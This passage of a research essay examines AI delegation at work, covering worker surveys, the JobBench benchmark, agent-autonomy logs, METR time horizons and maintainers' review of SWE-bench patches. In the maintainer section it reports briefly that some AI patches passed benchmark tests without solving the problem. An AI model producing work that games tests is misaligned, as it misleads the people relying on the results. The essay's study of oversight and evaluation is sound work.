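Some surveys come closer to measuring delegation by asking what people use AI for. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 51% of employees who used AI did so for writing and editing and 49% for search or research, but only 16% for automation. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 66% of firms that used AI used it only to augment tasks. The National CIO Review's *Workplace AI Growth Continues Despite Limited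 System Change* reports that 27% of people who use AI at work told Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos that it had replaced some tasks they used to do themselves. This last figure comes nearest to measuring delegation, but a person may still read what the AI produces.

### The tasks workers want AI to take

Between January and May 2025, a Stanford team surveyed 1,500 workers in 104 occupations about individual tasks for *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025). They recruited the workers through LinkedIn and the online work platforms Prolific and Upwork. The workers rated 844 tasks from O\*NET, all of which people do on a computer at least once a month, and each person rated only tasks they knew from their own job. They first talked about their work in a short recorded interview, and before rating a task they considered whether they enjoyed it and whether they worried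 about losing their job. The team named the resulting database WORKBank.

The first question asked workers how much they would want an AI system to do a task for them if the system could do all of it, from 1 for not at all to 5 for entirely. The average answer was above 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more and about 6% averaged 2 or less, although averaging several people's answers tends to pull scores toward the middle.

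When workers were favorable or neutral about automating a task, they most often said (in 69% of cases) that it would free up time for more valuable work. In 47% of cases they said the task was repetitive, in 47% that AI might improve the quality, and in 26% that the task was stressful. Reporters most wanted AI to check reference materials for facts.

People in arts, design and media were much less willing, and their average rating was above 3 for only 17.1% of their tasks. One participant wanted AI to make the workflow less tedious but added, "No content creation". Across all occupations, workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a rank correlation of −0.28) and tasks where they feared for their jobs (−0.22). Both correlations are weak, so enjoyment and job fears explain little of the difference between tasks.

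In the interviews, 28% of participants expressed fear, concern or another negative feeling about using AI in their daily work. Of those, 45% (about one in eight of all participants) did not trust its accuracy or reliability, 23% feared that it would replace them, and 16% thought it lacked human qualities. The interviewer had asked about daily work in general, so these answers don't show which tasks people would keep because they distrust AI's accuracy or reliability.

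The ten occupations most eager for automation accounted for only 1.26% of use in Claude's logs from around the same time. Shao and colleagues concluded that usage data can lag behind what workers need. But the figure doesn't account for how many people work in those occupations, and a small occupation would produce few conversations even if its members were eager for automation.

### Workers' wishes and experts' ratings

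Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI researchers and practitioners rate how well current AI agents could do the same tasks. At least two experts rated each task, and they agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.54 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). The rank correlation between the experts' ratings and the workers' wishes was 0.17, so the ratings barely predict whether the people who do a task want to hand it over. The paper calls the tasks that AI could do but workers want to keep the "red light" zone, and warns that automating them may meet resistance.

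A weak correlation is less surprising because workers were told to imagine that the AI could do the task completely, so their answers should not depend much on whether it could.

A second question used what Shao and colleagues call the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels:

| Level | What the person contributes |
|---|---|
| H1 | Nothing, because the AI handles the whole task |
| H2 | A little input at a few points |
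| H3 | An equal share, and the pair does better than either alone |
| H4 | Input without which the AI could not complete the task |
| H5 | Continuous involvement |

Workers and experts chose the same level of human involvement for 26.9% of tasks. Workers chose more than the experts thought necessary for 47.5%, and less for about a quarter. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often chose equal partnership. Only editors mostly chose H5. The experts mostly chose H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents.

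The workers were asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". The paper describes their answers as the level of involvement they desire, but the question is closer to one about what AI can do. A proofreader who chose H4 may have believed that an AI left alone would miss errors. So some of the 47.5% is probably disagreement about AI's ability. The workers knew the tasks better and the experts knew the systems better, and the study did not run agents on the tasks to find out who was right. Both sets of ratings date from early 2025, before the release of GPT-5, so the experts' view of what AI could do is out of date.

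### JobBench

Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) built *JobBench*, a benchmark based on what workers want automated. They picked 35 occupations in which the average desire for automation was above 3, favoring those with the largest total wages. Within each occupation, they kept the duties that workers wanted automated and that an agent could do with digital files. They built 130 tasks with the help of people who work in those fields.

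In one JobBench task for reporters, the agent has to compare water-quality data, federal guidance and health surveillance records from different years, work out where contamination exceeded legal thresholds, identify the communities at highest risk and assemble material for a story. Li and colleagues contrast this with GDPval's reporter task, in which the AI turns a ready-made packet of sources into an article. JobBench's files can contradict one another, so the agent has to decide which source to believe.

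A language model grades the work against an average of 35.6 yes-or-no criteria per task. The criteria form chains that follow an expert's reasoning, and the agent earns a chain's points only if it meets every criterion in it. Getting the right number by the wrong method earns nothing for that chain. If a chain had five criteria and an agent met each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would earn the points only 59% of the time. The score for a task is

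Σwz / Σw,

where w is the weight of a chain and z is 1 if the agent completes the chain and 0 if it doesn't.

On the harder half of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code scored 45.9%, the highest of 36 combinations of model and agent software. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex scored 42.7%, and no model from a company other than Anthropic or OpenAI exceeded 19%. Scores had been rising fast. Claude Opus 4, released eleven months before Opus 4.7, scored 21.9% in the same software. Newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out after the paper, so the best score is probably higher now.

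A score of 45.9% is the weighted share of reasoning chains that the agent got completely right. It doesn't mean that the agent finished 45.9% of the tasks or that a professional would have beaten it on the rest. GDPval's win rate measures something else, so GPT-5.4's 83.0% there can't be compared directly with its 38.9% on JobBench.

Li and colleagues kept a task only if the agents they tried had together completed more than 90% of its chains over several runs. For 95.4% of the chains in the final benchmark, at least one agent had succeeded at least once, but the best single agent got fewer than half of the points. Some of that gap may arise because agents succeed on one run and fail on the next, and some because different agents are good at different things. A worker who gave one of these tasks to one agent could not count on a correct result, even though nearly every part of it was within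 reach of some agent. The filter also removed the tasks that agents did worst on, so scores on all the tasks workers want automated would probably be lower.

Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 64.2%, on tasks from arts and media, a field whose workers wanted to automate little of their work. JobBench includes only duties that workers were willing to give up, so the score doesn't measure performance on the creative work they wanted to keep. But agents were not unusually bad at the tasks these workers would delegate, despite their reluctance to delegate others.

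### What Claude users think AI can do

WORKBank's participants may never have used AI for the tasks they were describing. Anthropic instead surveyed regular Claude users, beginning in April 2026, and linked their answers to records of how they used it from mid-May to early June. It looked at up to 20 sessions per person and excluded anyone with fewer than five, which left about 9,700 people. They are not typical of the workforce, since about 30% worked in computing, 23% worked in management, and only 12% were women.

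Anthropic asked people what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own today, and what share they expected it could do in a year. They chose from five bands ranging from "almost none" to "nearly all". Nearly six in ten picked a higher band for next year than for today, and more than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks by then.

People with at least 15 years' work experience estimated today's share at about 10 percentage points lower than people in their first year of work did. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have built up knowledge of their particular setting that is hard for AI to match. When it asked what AI would never be able to do, the most common answers were about judgment and understanding context. Experienced workers were especially likely to mention building trust and managing people.

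If experienced workers notice failures that beginners miss, their lower estimate is the better one, which would support Breunig's idea of watching experts. But they may also do different work from beginners. Someone who spends most of the day settling disputes between colleagues could know no more about AI than a new hire and still be right that it can do little of their job. The survey didn't test whose estimates were right, and people can be wrong about how AI affects their own work, as when developers in one experiment misjudged its effect on their speed.

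People who delegated in a larger share of their sessions thought AI could do more of their work, both today and in a year. Anthropic counted a session as delegation if the person gave Claude a task with little input of their own, including when they only sent the work back for a change such as a more casual tone. The records don't show whether people checked the results.

Anthropic offers two explanations. People who hand over whole tasks may learn from the results what AI can finish by itself, or people who already believe AI can do their work may be more willing to hand it over. The first explanation would make heavy delegators a good source of information about AI's ability, but under the second, their estimates would only reflect what they already believed.

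The data cannot separate the two explanations because both predict the same pattern, and Anthropic observed each person's belief and behavior only around the same time. It found similar patterns when it replaced delegation with the share of sessions spent on work or in Claude Code, but enthusiasm could drive those too. People's jobs are a third possible explanation, since someone whose work consists of tasks AI does well has good reason both to delegate more and to give a higher estimate. To find out whether delegating changes what people believe, researchers would have to question the same people before and after they start delegating, or randomly assign some people to delegate more and compare their estimates with everyone else's.

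Other results suggest that how much people delegate depends on their attitudes as well as the models' ability. People who delegated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding a new job. Women's share of automated sessions was 7.3 percentage points lower than men's after Anthropic adjusted for occupation, although both had access to the same models. Women and men in the same occupation may still do different tasks, and the survey included few women.

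### Keeping a task and doubting the AI

A worker may keep a task because they expect the AI to fail at it or because they don't want to give it up. WORKBank's first question is about the second reason, since workers had to assume that the AI could do the task. Anthropic's question about the share of tasks AI could do alone is only about ability. WORKBank covers both what workers want and how much human help they think AI would need on the same tasks, so researchers could look for tasks that workers want to keep even though they think AI would need little help. Refusals of those tasks would be the weakest evidence of what AI can or can't do.

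The worked example from the first section shows that a professional can think well of the AI and still want to keep a task. Doing the $500 task herself costs her $115 on average, and delegating it to an AI that is right 95% of the time costs $27. If she enjoys the work enough to value doing it at $90, her effective cost falls to $25, so she keeps it. If she values it at more than $113, she would keep it even if the AI never made a mistake. Her employer gets none of that enjoyment and would delegate the task, so whether she keeps it depends partly on who decides.

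Some answers don't distinguish between the two reasons. A manager who says that AI will never build trust with clients may mean that it would say the wrong things, or that clients want to deal with a person whatever it says. A better model could overcome the first objection, but the second would remain unless clients changed their minds.

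## How much freedom people give AI agents

Unlike surveys of what people believe AI could do, logs of AI agents record what people let it do. Agents take actions as well as answer questions, so their users have to decide how closely to watch them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026 with agents built on Claude. Some come from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where Anthropic can follow a session from start to finish. The rest come from the API, where it sees each tool call (one use of a tool, such as running a command) but can't link the calls into sessions.

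In Claude Code, the user types an instruction, and Claude works until it finishes, it stops to ask something, or the user interrupts. Anthropic calls this a turn. The logs record how long each turn lasts, whether the user approved actions one by one or let them all through automatically, and whether the user interrupted. Anthropic can see less of what happens through the API, so it had Claude read a sample of almost a million tool calls and judge whether a person was involved and whether anyone could undo the action.

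These measures show how closely people watch an agent while it works but, like the chat records, not whether anyone checks the result. One programmer may let Claude edit forty files without asking, then read every changed line before the code goes live. Another may approve each edit without looking and never open the files. In the logs, the first programmer appears to give Claude more freedom, although the second checks less.

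### Approvals and interruptions

By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn this off. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is over 40%. Interruptions also become more common with experience, rising from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. A later Anthropic study found that sessions typically have about four turns. If interruptions fell on turns at random, users with around 10 sessions would interrupt at least once in about 19% of sessions, and more experienced users in about 31%.

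Anthropic attributes both trends to a change in how people supervise agents. People who approve every step rarely need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next one, while those who let the agent run have to interrupt when it goes wrong. On this reading, experienced users have shifted from checking each action to monitoring the whole job.

Other explanations are possible. Experienced users may bring harder tasks, which need more correction. Because manual approval is the default, some of the rise in auto-approval may just come from people finding the setting. Dissatisfied users had probably left early, as in chat.

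Users sometimes interrupt Claude for reasons other than a mistake. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to continue alone. The 7% closest to a refusal to delegate came from users who wanted to do the next step themselves, such as testing or releasing the code.

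Manual approvals are even harder to interpret. People approve 93% of agents' permission requests, according to *The human in the loop illusion*, published in the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Many of those requests are presumably harmless, but a person who clicks "yes" all day may stop reading them. In August 2026 Willison wrote that this "confirmation fatigue" is real and that Claude Code's auto mode, in which software screens the agent's actions, is a better solution than constant requests. If many users switch to auto mode, the logs will contain far fewer manual approvals, even if nobody trusts Claude more.

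Claude also limits its own freedom by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupt it. It offers a choice between approaches in 35% of these pauses. In 12%, it needs credentials or access, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño found to be the most common barrier in office jobs. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may ask at the wrong moments, so these pauses are only a rough guide to where it needs help.

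### Human involvement and reversible actions

On the API, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer).

Anthropic found in manual checks that Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so 73% is probably too high an estimate of direct involvement. But a business may review an agent's work later, in its own software, where Anthropic can't see it. The sample also counts each tool call separately, so an agent that edits a hundred files affects the results far more than one that sends a single invoice.

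The 0.8% may reflect the kind of work agents do rather than people keeping irreversible decisions for themselves. Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls, and programmers can usually restore an earlier version of a file. The logs contain only the actions that the agent took. To find out whether people withhold irreversible actions, researchers would also need to know how many came up and who took them.

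People appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic's explanation is that approving hundreds of steps one at a time is impractical, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Anthropic also had Claude score each action for risk and autonomy, from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Few groups scored high on both, and Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest were security tests rather than real work. This fits the model in the first section, in which people watch more closely when an error would be more serious. The scores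 are Claude's own estimates, and Anthropic considers them useful only for comparing actions.

### The case for a deployment overhang

The median turn in Claude Code lasts about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes around the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic reasons that if ability alone determined how long Claude worked, each better model should have produced a jump. More likely, heavy users were coming to trust Claude and giving it more ambitious work, and the product was improving. Anthropic concludes that there is a significant deployment overhang, or unused capacity for autonomy.

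The smooth rise is weaker evidence than it looks. Users don't all change models on release day, and they need time to learn what a new one can do, so a sudden gain in ability could still appear in the logs as a gradual climb. A faster model also finishes its turns sooner. From mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this happened because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people came back from the holidays to more tightly defined work tasks. If a change in users and projects could shorten the longest turns, it could also have lengthened them in the autumn.

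Anthropic also cites its own staff's use of Claude Code. Between August and December 2025, Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. They gave Claude more freedom and got better results, but this would also happen if freedom kept pace with ability and there were no overhang.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, also argue that models can already do more than people ask of them. All three companies sell agents, so they gain if customers conclude that their own caution is what limits the use of agents.

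### METR's time horizons

Anthropic's third piece of evidence compares its logs with tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can do, in terms of the time a skilled person needs for them. It times people on a set of software tasks, has AI agents attempt the same tasks, and then fits a curve for each agent, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes. In its simplest form the curve is

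p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, p is the agent's chance of success and β sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is called the 50% time horizon. A horizon of five hours means that the agent succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours. The agent itself may finish much sooner.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's paper introducing the measure, put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR enlarged its test to 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours (METR, 2026). By then the best model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*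 that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. The 95% confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of the test's tasks, and few were long enough to show its limits.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of tasks that models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months (Faisal, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, 2026). Models did much worse on work that needs judgment. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). People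 were also better than the models at scoring philosophical arguments.

The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for errors in the human times, many of which rest on few attempts or on guesses. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all too long or too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

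When Anthropic published its study, Opus 4.5 had a horizon of nearly five hours, measured by how long the tasks would take a person. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes, measured by how long Claude ran. Anthropic gave reasons not to compare these numbers directly. METR's agents work alone in an ideal setting where mistakes have no consequences, whereas in Claude Code people interrupt and Claude stops to ask questions. The two numbers also measure different kinds of time. If Claude can do a five-hour job in 40 minutes, a user who lets it run that long is already using its full horizon. If Claude stops to ask a question after each of eight turns, the same job appears in the logs as eight short turns. Anthropic still concluded that the two measures together suggest that people give models less freedom than the models can handle.

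A 50% chance of success is also far below the 91.8% that the first section's worked example required for leaving a $500 task unread. Rearranging METR's curve gives the task length at which an agent reaches any chance of success p:

t = h × [(1 − p)/p]^(1/β).

With β = 1 and a 50% horizon of five hours, the agent succeeds 91.8% of the time only on tasks of about 27 minutes. With a 40-hour horizon, that rises to about three and a half hours. If β is lower, both times are shorter. A programmer who plans to test the code can accept a much lower success rate, so the 50% horizon is more relevant to how long she lets the agent run than to whether she reads the code.

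Agents may also perform much worse on real work than on METR's tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style estimates for the same models were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as in Google's. These ratios are rough because the estimates were extrapolated from scores on other benchmarks. Even if the ratios are several times too high, agents fail on much shorter tasks in real work than the tests suggest, and much of the apparent overhang disappears.

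### The same model in different products

Anthropic's June index compares how people use Claude in different products, which avoids the problem of comparing human time with running time. It scores each conversation from 1 to 5 for how much Claude decided for itself. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average than the chat app and Cowork, an agent for general office work, and higher for 26 of 31 kinds of output. About two-thirds of the difference arose because people gave Claude more freedom on the same kinds of task. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

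Claude Code sessions use the strongest models more often, with 54% using Opus compared with 10% in chat and Cowork. This explains only part of the gap, because Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the mid-sized Sonnet models. Anthropic concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

The people who use the two products differ, however. Someone who writes blog posts in a programming tool is probably technically skilled, and may have saved detailed instructions and earlier posts for Claude to work from. A single prompt can then contain as much guidance as 13 rounds of chat. Anthropic didn't assign people to products at random, so its comparison can't fully separate the effect of the product from the effect of who uses it.

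Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

The study also rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. An accountant who had never written Python could count as an expert if she told Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must follow. A prompt from an expert led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with about five actions and 600 words for a prompt from a novice. The pattern held after Anthropic adjusted for the kind of work, the value of the task, the user's occupation and the type of model. Experts got more work from the same tool with each instruction, which supports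 Breunig's advice to watch them.

Experts' use of long chains of actions seems to conflict with Anthropic's finding from chat, where experienced users were less likely to hand over a task and leave Claude alone. But long use of a product is different from knowing a subject, and an expert can start a long chain of actions and still correct the result. Expert sessions also succeeded more often. By the strictest measure, which requires hard evidence such as passing tests, 15% of novice sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at intermediate level or above.

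The expertise ratings are partly circular because Claude judged expertise from the session transcript, using signs such as whether the user corrected Claude or the reverse. A session that went well could make its user look more expert. Anthropic also couldn't see whether anyone used the code afterward. It left out automated runs with no person present, which make up a substantial share of activity and are where people give Claude the most freedom.

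### Longer tasks in Codex

OpenAI has published similar data for Codex, its agent for coding and other work. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) estimated how long each request would have taken an experienced person without AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of individual users who sent at least one request that would have taken an hour or more rose from 35.4% to 70.2%, and the share who sent at least one eight-hour request rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. Users tended to ask for the largest piece of work first and for narrower changes later in the same conversation.

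The durations are estimates of working time that GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, made by reading each conversation. Johnston and colleagues checked the model on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming site, by comparing its estimates with the average time of the five fastest solvers. The correlation was 0.65, so the estimates explained about 42% of the variation, which is enough to tell easy problems from hard ones. But competition problems are short and self-contained, so the test is weak evidence of whether the model can recognize an eight-hour job in a real company's code.

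The measure also rises when people use Codex more. If each request has a small chance q of being an eight-hour one, and each user sends n requests, the share of users who send at least one eight-hour request is 1 − (1 − q)^n. Heavier use alone would raise that share from 2.1% to 25.6% only if each user sent about 14 times as many requests. Heavier use probably explains part of the rise, and larger requests the rest.

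The paper does not measure the quality of the agents' work. A user who asks for a day's work may get a finished program or something unusable, and the figures would be the same. They show that people are more willing to ask for such work, which may reflect better models or only more optimism. Users also have little reason not to ask, since a failed attempt loses them little more than the time it takes to notice the failure.

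Johnston and colleagues, some of whom are OpenAI employees and two of whom were paid contractors, compared three groups of users in June 2026:

| | Individual accounts | Organizations | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's share of all text generated in Codex and ChatGPT | 16.5% | 63.3% | 99.8% |
| Codex users who never ran two agents at once that week | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Codex users who used a saved set of instructions that week | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |

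Johnston and colleagues argue that if ability alone determined adoption, use should look similar wherever the same model is available. OpenAI's staff have no usage limits, know the models well and often work on tasks closely related to the systems themselves. The change in its legal and recruiting teams is more informative because their work is more like that of other companies. Codex's share of those teams' output was near zero in January, reached about 20% by early April, and then rose to 75% within a month, while the company was running training sessions on using Codex at work. The contracts and job applications can't have changed much in that month. The models and the app may have improved, but the training probably explains much of the increase.

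This is good evidence that people can be slow to use an ability that already exists, although the legal staff may still have read every draft Codex produced.

### Limits that companies set

Businesses that build their own agents tend to give them little freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people who build agents, carried out between April and November 2025. The survey results cover 86 systems in regular use or a pilot phase. Of the builders who answered the question about steps, 68% had agents that take ten steps or fewer before a person intervenes, and 47% had agents that take fewer than five. To check quality, 74% relied on human judgment and 52% on another AI model, often both.

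Most limits on the agents' freedom were deliberate. In 16 of the 20 interviews, the agent followed a sequence of tasks that people had set in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. It works alone within each stage but can't change the order. Some agents could only read data, including one that investigated faults in computer systems and wrote reports for engineers but couldn't change the live system. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated test environment with strict automated checks.

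The teams gave several reasons for limiting agents' steps, including delays, complex problems and the agents' unpredictable plans. Their main difficulty in development was making the agents reliable. This supports Rabanser and colleagues' argument that a high average score isn't enough for autonomy. It also counts against the idea that people withhold freedom mainly out of habit, because these builders knew their systems well, had chosen some of the strongest models available, and wanted to save labor.

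How much freedom teams gave agents also depended on whether they could check the work. Coding agents can quickly check their code by compiling it and running tests. The insurance agent's builders learn of a mistake only when money is lost or a patient's approval is delayed. Discussing its own findings, Anthropic noted that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take as much expertise as doing it, which could slow the growth of trust in those fields.

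Two of the teams, including the insurance one, review only some of the answers. A second model scores its confidence in each answer, and experts read those with low scores and a random sample of the rest. The others go out unread. A yes-or-no survey question about whether such a team delegates the task would not capture this arrangement.

Only 60 builders in the study answered the question about steps and only 31 answered the one about checking, and many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events. A step isn't a standard unit, so the figures can't be compared exactly with Claude Code's average of around 10 actions per prompt. Models have improved a great deal since late 2025, so builders may have loosened the limits they set on agents. Pan and colleagues present the percentages as a description of how builders worked at the time, and they think human review may remain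 a deliberate part of the design even as agents improve.

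## Two experiments on how well developers judge AI's work

Logs and surveys show how closely people supervise AI, but not whether they supervise it too closely or too little. Finding that out requires a measure that doesn't depend on those people's own choices. METR has made two such measurements with open-source programmers. In one, it asked project maintainers whether they would accept AI-written code that had passed a benchmark's tests. In the other, it timed programmers working with and without AI, and compared the times with the programmers' own beliefs about how AI affected their speed.

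### What SWE-bench Verified measures

Open-source projects publish their code, and anyone can propose a change, called a pull request. The changed lines are called a patch. A maintainer, who helps run the project, reads the proposal, often asks for revisions, and merges it into the version everyone uses once satisfied. Merging is a form of sign-off, because the maintainers have to fix the code if it breaks later.

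SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests AI models on problems drawn from old pull requests. Each problem is a bug report or feature request that someone has since resolved in one of 12 Python software projects. The model gets the text of the request and the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch. The patch must then pass every one of a set of tests that the model wasn't given. Some of these tests fail on the old code, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything else.

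In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems to remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. The remaining 500 became SWE-bench Verified, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). AI companies then quoted their models' scores on it for about a year and a half. Maintainers do not look at the patches during scoring.

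### Patches that passed the tests

In March 2026 METR reported an experiment in which maintainers did review AI patches. It recruited two maintainers from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. Those three projects supply 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR put the patches on GitHub in a private copy of each project and asked the maintainers to accept each one or request changes, as they normally would. Like GDPval's graders, the maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had done the work.

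METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, but on average they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so they seem to have disagreed with the original decisions mostly over finishing touches. To allow for these rejections, METR divided the agents' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%.

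After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was 24 percentage points below the benchmark score on average, with a standard error of 2.7 points. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The gap appeared in all three projects, ranging from 18 points at scikit-learn to 43 at pytest. Only one maintainer judged the pytest patches, so the difference may come from the project's standards or from one strict reviewer.

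The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches had poor code quality, such as a style that broke the project's conventions. Others solved the problem but damaged other code, and still others passed the tests without solving the problem. The Decoder quotes METR as saying that "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections were for basic failures of this last kind, so the maintainers were not just rejecting patches over matters of taste.

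Hiding authorship matters because reviewers treat code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked reviewers how willing they would be to accept, without asking for more explanation, a change that had passed a project's automated checks. For every type of change, reviewers who rated the AI-written version lower outnumbered those who rated it higher. The difference was largest for refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI version lower and 21 rated it higher. There was no evidence that the penalty depended on reviewing experience. METR's maintainers may sometimes have guessed that a patch came from an AI, but a penalty for authorship probably explains little of the 24-point gap.

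METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models can do. Human contributors usually get comments and try again, whereas the agents had a single attempt, and METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the quality problems. The review was also unusual in ways that both hurt and helped the agents. The maintainers could not run the projects' automated checks, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents. For delegation, though, the first attempt is what counts, because a person who uses the result without reading it never sends it back.

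### Whether the gap has closed

The gap also shortens METR's 50% time horizons. METR estimated Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon at about 50 minutes when it used the tests to judge success, but at about 8 minutes when it used the maintainers' decisions. METR trusts the size of this difference more than any trend over time, because the problems in SWE-bench Verified don't vary much in length.

The trend is more disputed. The maintainers' acceptance rate rose about 10 points a year more slowly than the test scores did, but this result is fragile. If only models that were the best available when they were released are counted, the difference falls to 4 points, with a standard error of 12. A blogger at Entropic Thoughts compared several curves and found that a constant acceptance rate predicted the data better than a gentle rise. The blogger concluded that language models had not become better at programming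 for over a year, but conceded that nobody had measured the newest models as carefully.

A test of five models on 95 problems is too small to support that conclusion, and the acceptance rate misses some of the progress. Acceptance hardly changed between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, but many patches went from failing the tests to passing them and falling short only on code quality. A maintainer would reject both kinds of patch, just as the professional in the first section's worked example kept reading the AI's work while its errors fell fiftyfold. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, who co-wrote the study, pointed out that even a tenfold gap closes quickly when abilities double every three to six months.

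Some newer evidence comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, cite METR's finding as one reason for building it. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. They also specified what they would require before merging a solution. A patch that misses any blocking requirement scores zero, while one that meets them all earns a weighted score for the other criteria, such as readability.

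In June 2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The share of patches that cleared every blocker must be at least as high as these scores, since a cleared patch can still lose points. The results can't be compared directly with METR's, because the tasks are harder and the models received each project's guidelines. There is also no score for human-written patches to use as a comparison. The scores are probably out of date, since stronger models have come out and Cognition's public ranking has moved to version 2.0, as Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes.

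One FrontierCode task shows what a maintainer can object to in code that works. The model has to write a function that prints warnings and use it everywhere the program prints one. For warnings several lines long, Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. The output is the same for now, but if somebody later changed where the function sends warnings, the first line would go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer treats this flaw as a reason to reject the patch, and no test of the program's current behavior would reveal it.

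### Errors in the tests

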